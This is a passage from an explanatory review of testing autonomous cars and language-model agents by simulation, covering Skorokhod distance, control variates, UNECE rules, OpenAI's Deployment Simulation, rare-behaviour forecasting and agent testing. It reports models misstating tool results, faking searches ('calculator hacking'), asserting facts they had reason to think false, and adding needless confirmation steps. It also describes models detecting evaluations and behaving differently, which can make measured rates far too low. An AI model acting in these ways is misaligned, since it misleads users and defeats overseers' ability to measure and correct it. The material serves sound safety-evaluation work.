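Part of the disagreement came from the track tests. In one test case, the closest distance was 4.8 metres in simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. The crew had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so its timing varied. Other differences probably came from the simulator. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope properly, and the simulated lidar may have produced fewer points than the real lidar.

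Fremont and colleagues also tried a way to transfer guarantees that doesn't weaken as failures become rarer. They fed the timings recorded on the track back into the simulator and calculated the Skorokhod distance between the car's real and simulated paths. This distance is roughly the largest gap between the two paths after a small adjustment to their timing, with one metre counting the same as one second. If the distance never exceeded some limit, any simulated run that was safe by more than that limit would also be safe in reality.

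The measured distances were about 5 to 11, but even the safest of the seven cases had passed in simulation by only 3.45 metres. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car.

### Comparisons since 2025

Simulators have improved a lot since then, but most researchers measure the improvement by comparing sensor data or the car's speed or path. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed in 2026, 132 compare simulation directly with reality. Only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight report how often the system passed or failed or a human had to take over. The survey therefore calls for shared collections of paired runs that report all four combinations of simulated and real verdicts, with separate figures for routine situations and for those close to the pass/fail boundary.

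*SimFusion* (2026) uses these four combinations to compare a fast, simple simulator with a slower, more detailed one. The researchers ran 592 scenarios in both and trained classifiers to predict where the two would agree, which could save testers a lot of computing time. However, the detailed simulator stands in for the real car, so an error common to both simulators counts as agreement. The researchers also chose scenarios to balance passes and failures, so the simulators would probably agree at a different rate in ordinary traffic.

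To limit false alarms, *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each test case in three simulators and treats a failure as valid only if it appears in all three. This prevents a flaw in just one simulator from being mistaken for a fault in the car.

Requiring all three simulators to reproduce a failure also discards real faults. If each simulator independently reproduced a real fault 80% of the time, all three would do so only 51% of the time. A developer with little time for debugging may accept this, but a safety assessor should worry more about the discarded failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues also point out that agreement among simulators doesn't establish agreement with reality, because the simulators may share the same mistakes.

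### Correcting a simulated average with real runs

A tester can combine a few real runs with many simulated ones without assuming that the simulator is accurate. This requires measuring some situations both in reality and in simulation. The tester averages the results of the many simulated runs, then corrects that average by the average difference between the paired real and simulated results.

Suppose we want to estimate how close the car comes to another vehicle. In 10,000 simulated runs, the average closest distance is 12.0 metres. In 100 paired runs, the real car came on average 0.5 metres closer than the simulated one. Subtracting this difference gives a corrected estimate of 11.5 metres.

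Statisticians call this the method of control variates. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply it to robots and cars, and they note that prediction-powered inference uses a similar idea with predicted labels in place of simulated results. With n pairs of real results F and simulated results G, and k further simulated results G′, the estimate is

(1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ).

Setting β = 1 gives the simple correction above. The best value of β gives more weight to the simulator the better its results track the real ones, and the variance of the estimate is then

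(Var(F)/n) · (1 − ρ²k/(k + n)),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. Using the real runs alone would give a variance of Var(F)/n.

Suppose the real distances in the example have a standard deviation of 5 metres and the correlation is 0.9. The 100 real runs alone give a standard error of 0.50 metres. Adding the simulations reduces it to 0.22 metres, a precision that would take about 500 real runs without them. If the correlation were 0.3, adding the simulations would reduce the standard error only to 0.48 metres.

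With this method, a bad simulator makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, since the pairs measure the simulator's average error. This depends on drawing both the pairs and the additional simulations from the same distribution of situations as real use. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect data mainly from interesting or dangerous situations instead.

Their best result comes from a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. They had 138 paired runs at intersections and 781 additional simulated ones. For the closest distance to another vehicle, combining them reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Without the simulator, the developer would have needed 807 real runs to match that precision. On curved roads, with 75 pairs and 423 additional simulations, the reduction was 69.5%.

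At the intersections, the correlation was 0.995. Even a perfect simulator could have reduced the variance by only 85%, because k/(k + n) in the formula was 0.85, so running more simulations would have helped more than improving the simulator. But all the pairs came from one version of the driving software, replayed on its own recorded drives. A new version may leave the recorded path, and the simulator would have to generate scenes that no camera recorded. The correlation could be lower in those scenes, and the tester would need new pairs to measure it.

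The method did poorly on a four-legged robot. The correlation between simulated and real errors in walking speed was only 0.07, so 400 more simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a function that predicts the real error from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but used a quarter of the real data, and the variance fell by about 6%. They estimate that matching this result without the simulator would take 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the pairs used for training. A 6% reduction in variance is equivalent to adding about 13 real tests to the 200.

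All these results concern averages, and Luo and colleagues say that they do not address rare, extreme outcomes. If a car fails once in a million runs, 138 pairs will almost certainly contain no real failure, and probably no disagreement between simulation and reality. Without a disagreement, the correction would be zero and the estimate would equal the simulated failure rate. By the 3/n rule, 138 pairs without a disagreement show only that the two verdicts differ in at most about 2.2% of runs. Lowering that limit to one in a million would again require three million real runs.

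Correlation also tends to be weaker for failures than for distances. If the car failed equally often in simulation and in reality but only half of the failures occurred in the same situations, the correlation would be about 0.5. Even unlimited simulation would then reduce the variance by only 25%.

### A safety guarantee with a validity estimate attached

A proof or simulation result usually depends on the model being right, and doesn't show what happens if the model is slightly wrong. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every safety guarantee a second number, the probability that the model behind it holds in a new environment.

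The researchers first run the system in one environment and record how often its vision network makes each kind of error in each state. They then turn these frequencies into ranges. For example, they might conclude that the network misses an obstacle in 2% to 8% of images. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities of moving between states are known only as ranges.

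A verification program then calculates the worst case over every combination of values within those ranges, which gives a statement such as "the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β".

Finally, the researchers collect data in the new environment and use Bayesian statistics to calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the true error rates there lie within the ranges. The full guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β.

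Suppose the network misses the obstacle in 10 of 200 images from the new environment. If every miss rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true rate lies between 2% and 8% is about 93%. If it misses the obstacle in 20 images, the probability falls to 13%, and the original guarantee is of almost no use there. Wider ranges would be more likely to include the new environment, but they would also make the worst case worse.

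The tester has to combine γ and β to get an overall safety figure. If nothing is known about the system when its error rates fall outside the ranges, the probability of a safe run is at least (1 − γ)(1 − β). With γ = 7% and β = 0.1%, that is 92.9%, so doubt about the model lowers the figure far more than the failures the model predicts.

More data can reduce this doubt quickly. With 100 misses in 2,000 images, the probability that the true rate lies outside the range falls below one in a million. This makes the approach more useful than a bound on total variation, but the result depends on the model's structure being correct. In a Markov model, the chance of an error depends only on the current state. A real camera that misses an obstacle in one image will often miss it in the next, because the glare or fog is still there. Two thousand consecutive images may therefore contain much less evidence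 than the calculation assumes.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial navigation task and on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a small car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. But both problems are much simpler than driving in traffic, and the method requires the vehicle's dynamics and true position as well as the network's estimate of that position. A developer could obtain the true position on an instrumented test track, but not easily on a public road.

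### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle standards forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and their virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring its performance after release.

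A simulator is credible when there is good reason to trust its results for a particular purpose. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, UNECE's earlier testing guidelines mainly recommend that developers compare virtual tests with physical ones and justify any claim that extends beyond the situations they compared. A developer who has checked a simulator against track tests in dry weather would therefore need a separate argument before using its results as evidence about snow.

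The rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Manufacturers submit evidence under Regulation No. 185 to get a type of vehicle approved. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explained before the vote that the Global Technical Regulation takes effect through each country's own rulemaking. This may be why reports give different starting dates. WAM expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption, whereas The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. As of early December 2026, the rules had been adopted, but few if any manufacturers can have taken a vehicle through the whole process.

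A method for judging the simulators themselves followed in November. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a specification from the International Organization for Standardization. Assessors using it examine how well the simulation environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use the result to support an application under Regulation No. 185 but still have to meet the regulation's requirements.

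The same simulator can be good enough for one claim and useless for another, so it makes sense to examine how testers use it. Euro NCAP, the organisation that gives new cars their safety ratings in Europe, also limits the claims a virtual test can support. Its protocol combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests, and within set procedures it lets manufacturers assume that the car perceives its surroundings perfectly. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that passing such a check does not show that the car's perception is reliable.

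It is harder to decide how closely a simulator must agree with reality. Sidley describes the draft Global Technical Regulation as relying on a manufacturer's safety management and evidence instead of explicit performance figures. That is understandable, since a fixed limit on simulator error would be too strict for some claims and far too loose for others. But approval authorities must then decide which physical comparisons are sufficient, which Lambertenghi and colleagues still list as an open research question. An authority could start by asking the manufacturer for the full table of simulated and real verdicts, an explanation of how it chose the cases, and the software version that produced the verdicts.

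## Testing language models and agents by simulated use

A chatbot's environment is easier to reproduce than a car's. A driving simulator has to imitate tyres, rain and other drivers, whereas a chatbot mostly receives text, which a tester can record and replay exactly. The hard parts are deciding whether a reply is acceptable and choosing which of countless possible conversations to test. Sifakis doubts that anyone can do either rigorously.

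### Interpretation and coverage

In 2026 Sifakis divided systems into technical and non-technical. A technical system has inputs and outputs from mathematical domains, and a formal condition defines which outputs are correct for each input. He counts ordinary software, chess programs and autopilots as technical. A non-technical system takes in or produces images, sounds or language, which someone has to interpret. For example, no formal rule leads from the question "What is the capital of France?" to the answer "Paris". He accepts that people can check factual answers unambiguously, but thinks a verdict on whether a reply is fair or unbiased has no objective value.

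Sifakis writes that without a coverage measure for natural language, testers rely on benchmarks, which are sets of questions compiled by experts. People judge the answers, within an agreed margin for interpretation. In his 2023 paper, he objected that nobody can show such benchmarks to be free of bias. He added that a finite set of questions and answers fits in a table, so a machine could pass any test of this kind by looking up the answers. This is also a practical problem, because a published benchmark's questions may be in a model's training data.

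The distinction between technical and non-technical works better for properties than for whole systems. A program can determine whether an end-to-end autopilot hit another car, even though the autopilot's camera input should make it a non-technical system. A program can also check whether code written by a language model runs, or whether the model used a tool it reported using. Judging whether a reply encourages an unhealthy emotional dependence requires interpretation, but a developer can write down criteria, have several people apply them separately, and measure how often they agree. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) treats this as the main task in developing agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, usually with tools. It argues that progress now depends on turning social and organisational goals into measures of success and practical tests.

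The lack of a coverage function matters most when a tester wants to show that a model never fails. To estimate how often it fails, the tester needs a representative sample of real use, which companies that run chatbots already have in their records.

### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026 the developer of ChatGPT described a method called Deployment Simulation in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The full account is by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and the company is about to release GPT-5.4. The researchers then take five steps:

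1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, after automatically removing identifying information. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers fix the instructions for a grader, a language model that acts as the oracle. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for GPT-5.4.
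5. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the two rates.

Each test case is the beginning of a real conversation, so the researchers don't have to estimate how often each topic comes up, whereas Wiesbrock estimated frequencies for trains and weather. They used about 1.3 million conversations with four models from August 2025 to March 2026, all from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so their rates apply only to the remaining kinds of use.

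They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as help with violence or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

A language model used as the oracle can judge a million replies, but small grading errors matter a lot when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 are bad, and the grader catches all of them but also flags one harmless reply in 1,000. It will report about 110 bad replies per 100,000, eleven times the true number. The forecast and the later measurement could still agree perfectly, because the same grader produces both. Agreement between them is therefore evidence that the simulation resembles real use, but not that the grader is right. OpenAI had checked its graders for earlier releases,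 but for some kinds of deception the graders rely on the model's written reasoning, so they would miss deception if that reasoning stopped revealing the model's intentions.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they looked at the outcomes. The published results use these later forecasts. The researchers also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models.

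OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. Errors varied widely by category, as these examples for GPT-5.4 show.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
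| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if the model had run a search.

OpenAI's existing method tests models on "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For harmful content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

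These percentages are 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where the prompts showed no difference between the old and new models, and the researchers counted each tie as wrong. Without those three cases, Deployment Simulation still did better, with 9 correct predictions out of 10 against 7, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. The ties also show a weakness of challenging prompts. Once models stop failing a fixed set, the set no longer helps predict changes in actual use, where extremist replies rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

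A simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation predicted the rate more accurately than this method in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues reasonably care more about large changes, but a developer can't tell before the release which categories will have them. The comparison is also sensitive to individual numbers. The researchers initially entered GPT-5.2's rate for false facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and correcting this turned a small average advantage for the simulation into a small disadvantage.

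The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times more common than predicted. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would have produced the same rates as actual use, because the model and the conversations were the same. The rates differed, and this difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

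The researchers suspect that they ran the model through different software from the one that serves users, and they have since changed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, but only another release can confirm that. Their experience also shows that when a model can use tools, a test has to reproduce the tools as well as the exact text.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found in retrospect that the audit would have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. They conclude that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. A behaviour that common would have appeared 20 times in the sample on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion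 also assumes that the audit always finds a behaviour that appears at least ten times, and one past success is not enough to show that.

### What the replay leaves out

Old conversations can't show what people will ask once a new model can do more. GPT-5.4 was similar enough to GPT-5.2 that most people probably used it much the same way. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a large jump in capability. They suggest using the most recent conversations, because misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week while one model was in use than from one model to the next.

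The method also misses rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but it would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations. Importance sampling could help if testers knew which conversations were risky.

Each replay also covers only one reply. In a real conversation, a slightly bad reply can change what the user writes next and lead to a much worse reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' estimates. That is reassuring about common misbehaviour in ordinary chats, but it is weak evidence about harms that build up over weeks.

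Outside testers don't have the company's records, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts identified the better of two models 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Outside testers could use such forecasts to detect large differences between models, but not to check a company's claim that some rate has fallen by a third.

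### Extrapolating to rare outputs

When a failure is too rare to appear in any sample of practical size, testers can try to estimate how close the model came to it. A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so a prompt that it refuses 999 times may succeed on the thousandth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts that each failed to produce the behaviour in one try can have very different values of p.

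Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one prompt in n exceeds. Testing 1,000 prompts gives a reasonable estimate of Q(100) and a rough one of Q(1,000), but a model in public use might receive a million such prompts. To extrapolate, the researchers convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives three possible shapes for the upper end of a distribution under fairly general conditions. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel shape. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a score then falls along a straight line:

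ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share equal to 1/n and solving gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds, which they convert back to a probability:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a and Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Every tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. If −ln Q(n) is 10 at n = 100 and 8 at n = 1,000 in the tests, the factor is 0.8.

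| Number of prompts (n) | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% | Test |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% | Test |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 0.17% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Small errors in the fitted line can cause large errors in the forecast. For a million prompts, the forecast would be 6.4% if the factor were 0.7 and 0.3% if it were 0.9. Ten scores may be too few to tell these factors apart.

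The worst prompt is only part of the risk, since many weak prompts can add up. If people send n prompts and get one reply to each, the chance of at least one bad reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance that at least one does is 63%, although an attacker could not rely on any single prompt.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these prompts to forecast the value for the worst prompt among tens of thousands. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures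 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The method did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. In another experiment, the researchers forecast how likely a model was to pick a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, given many different sets of instructions. The average error in the probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast, when no instructions in the test sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

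Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, because it can be calculated directly from the model's word probabilities. But an attacker would be satisfied with any wording that contained the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete replies and searched them for a telling keyword. The forecasts in that experiment were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

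The method assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which fails if attackers learn from their failures and change tactics. It also assumes that the test reaches far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied a related pattern, the rise in success rates with repeated attempts. For any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. A power law appears only in the average over many problems, when a good share of them have very small chances of success. This suggests that whether the straight line holds depends on the collection of prompts, so a line fitted to one collection may be wrong for another.

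The 3/n rule holds whatever the shape of the tail. If 1,000 random prompts produce no bad reply, the rule bounds the rate at 0.3% per prompt, which still allows 300 bad replies in 100,000. Jones and colleagues' estimate is far more informative, but it is a forecast rather than a bound. They checked it only on samples up to about a thousand times larger than the test, so applying it to billions of prompts would extrapolate well beyond the evidence.

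Other researchers estimate small probabilities directly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compares importance sampling with extrapolation from the model's internal activations. The experiments used small models and formally specified inputs, and Sifakis too would allow rigorous testing under those conditions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues focus on the model's own randomness, which safety testers usually ignore when they search for harmful inputs.

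### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A language model may behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 conversations that it classifies as real and in none that it classifies as tests. If it detects 99% of tests, the tester will measure a rate of 0.1 per 1,000, which is a hundred times too low. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

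Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as evaluations. The giveaways were often simple, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. GPT-5.2 gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. With these two rates, the model in the example would misbehave 9.46 times per 1,000 real conversations and 9.49 times per 1,000 simulated ones, so recognition would barely distort the result.

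Because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. In two groups of tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an evaluation in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned more generally about how somebody might be overseeing or scoring its work in 62% and 76% of these runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Such reasoning also affected its decisions more often in these tests than in simulated use.

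GPT-5.4 mentioned being in an evaluation in only 2.2 of every 100,000 real replies in March 2026, close to the forecast of 2.7. This rate doesn't measure what a model notices without writing it down. A more capable model may also notice cues that GPT-5.2 missed, so testers need to repeat the measurement for every new model.

Replaying real conversations avoids the problem partly because they are ordinary. To test whether a model would sabotage a safety system, a tester has to create an opportunity for it, since almost no real conversation contains one. The more dramatic that opportunity is, the more it looks like a test. Deployment Simulation therefore gives the most trustworthy results for common, mostly minor misbehaviour, while models recognising that they are being tested remains a serious problem in tests for the rare behaviour that would do the most harm.

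### Simulated tools and users for agents

An agent may read files, run programs and send messages hundreds of times during a task, so testing it means judging a long sequence of actions. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveys 262 papers on validating such systems and lists five assumptions of simple software testing that hold less well for agents.

| Usual assumption | What happens with an agent |
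|---|---|
| Repeating a test gives the same result | The agent may choose different steps each time |
| Tests of the parts support claims about the whole | Failures often come from how the model, its memory and its tools work together |
| Requirements are exact | Goals such as "escalate when appropriate" depend on the situation |
| The tester can fix the surroundings | Websites, data and people keep changing |
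| Testing ends before release | Memory and updates change the agent while it is in use |

A medical agent may recommend a reasonable treatment but base it on an out-of-date blood test. A test oracle that checks only the recommendation would pass the agent. Mirto and colleagues therefore want testers to judge the agent's whole sequence of states and actions.

Simulated environments are already the normal way to test language models and agents. Of the 262 papers, 175 used one and 54 used a real environment. Only 14 papers dealt mainly with whether an agent's behaviour stays acceptable over time, compared with 105 on how well it behaves in a task. These figures don't measure the quality of the studies, and a single reviewer selected the papers. They still suggest that there is far more evidence about how agents behave at first than about how they behave after long use.

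A simulated environment for an agent must supply believable responses from the agent's tools. Rebuilding the exact state of a company's computers is often impractical, and an unreleased model with access to the live systems could cause the damage that the tester wants to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to an agent based on GPT-5.4. The simulating model had access to the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run commands in the copied code and return the real output.

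The researchers measured realism by asking a judge model to tell the real ending of a task from a simulated one. Without the additional information, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

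This is good evidence that simulated tools can be realistic, but it is weakest when the new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a forecast would be most useful. The record of the original task is then less help, so the simulator has to invent more of the responses. GPT-5.4 also both simulated the tools and acted as the judge, and a stronger judge might have spotted more differences. The researchers forecast higher rates of misbehaviour for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 in most categories, but their paper doesn't compare this forecast with how GPT-5.5 actually behaved.

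Testers can also simulate the user. They might tell a language model to play a customer who wants to exchange a pair of shoes, and give it an order number to reveal when asked. Afterwards, an ordinary program can check whether the shop's database contains the right exchange. This avoids Sifakis's interpretation problem for that part of the task, because the program checks a database record instead of interpreting the conversation. The check doesn't show whether the agent was polite or misled the customer.

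A simulated customer may also be easier to deal with than a real one. If the customer always states its request clearly and never changes its mind, the agent will pass more often than it would in a real shop. Testers could measure this gap by comparing simulated conversations with recorded real ones, as engineers compare simulated drives with track tests. In 190 of the 262 papers in the survey, the agents worked without any human involvement, so there is less research on agents that have to work with people.

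### Being right every time

A high average score can hide the unreliability that matters most to someone who delegates work to a model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly.

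The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average score was 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five got at least one right answer in every family, so they had the ability but didn't use it reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

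Scores inevitably fall when they require several right answers instead of one. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four in a row right 89% of the time, so the drop to 86% doesn't show that the models are particularly confused by small changes of wording. Small error rates add up quickly over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete a hundred steps without an error only 5% of the time, although a good agent can notice and correct some of its mistakes.

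The exam meets Sifakis's objection about interpretation by using only questions with definite answers. Like the consistency checks for autopilots, it shows that a model can pass very hard tests and still fail an easy one. Kelly and colleagues note that recent models have reached gold-medal level in a programming contest and helped with formally verified mathematics. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where giving the models more time to reason helped much less than it did with text. A developer whose product handles only text would therefore learn more from the scores on text questions than from the overall score.

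Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 had got it wrong in four tries, and they favoured questions on which a failure would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it excludes easy questions that every model answered correctly, so the 86% is not an estimate of how reliable models are on easy questions in general.
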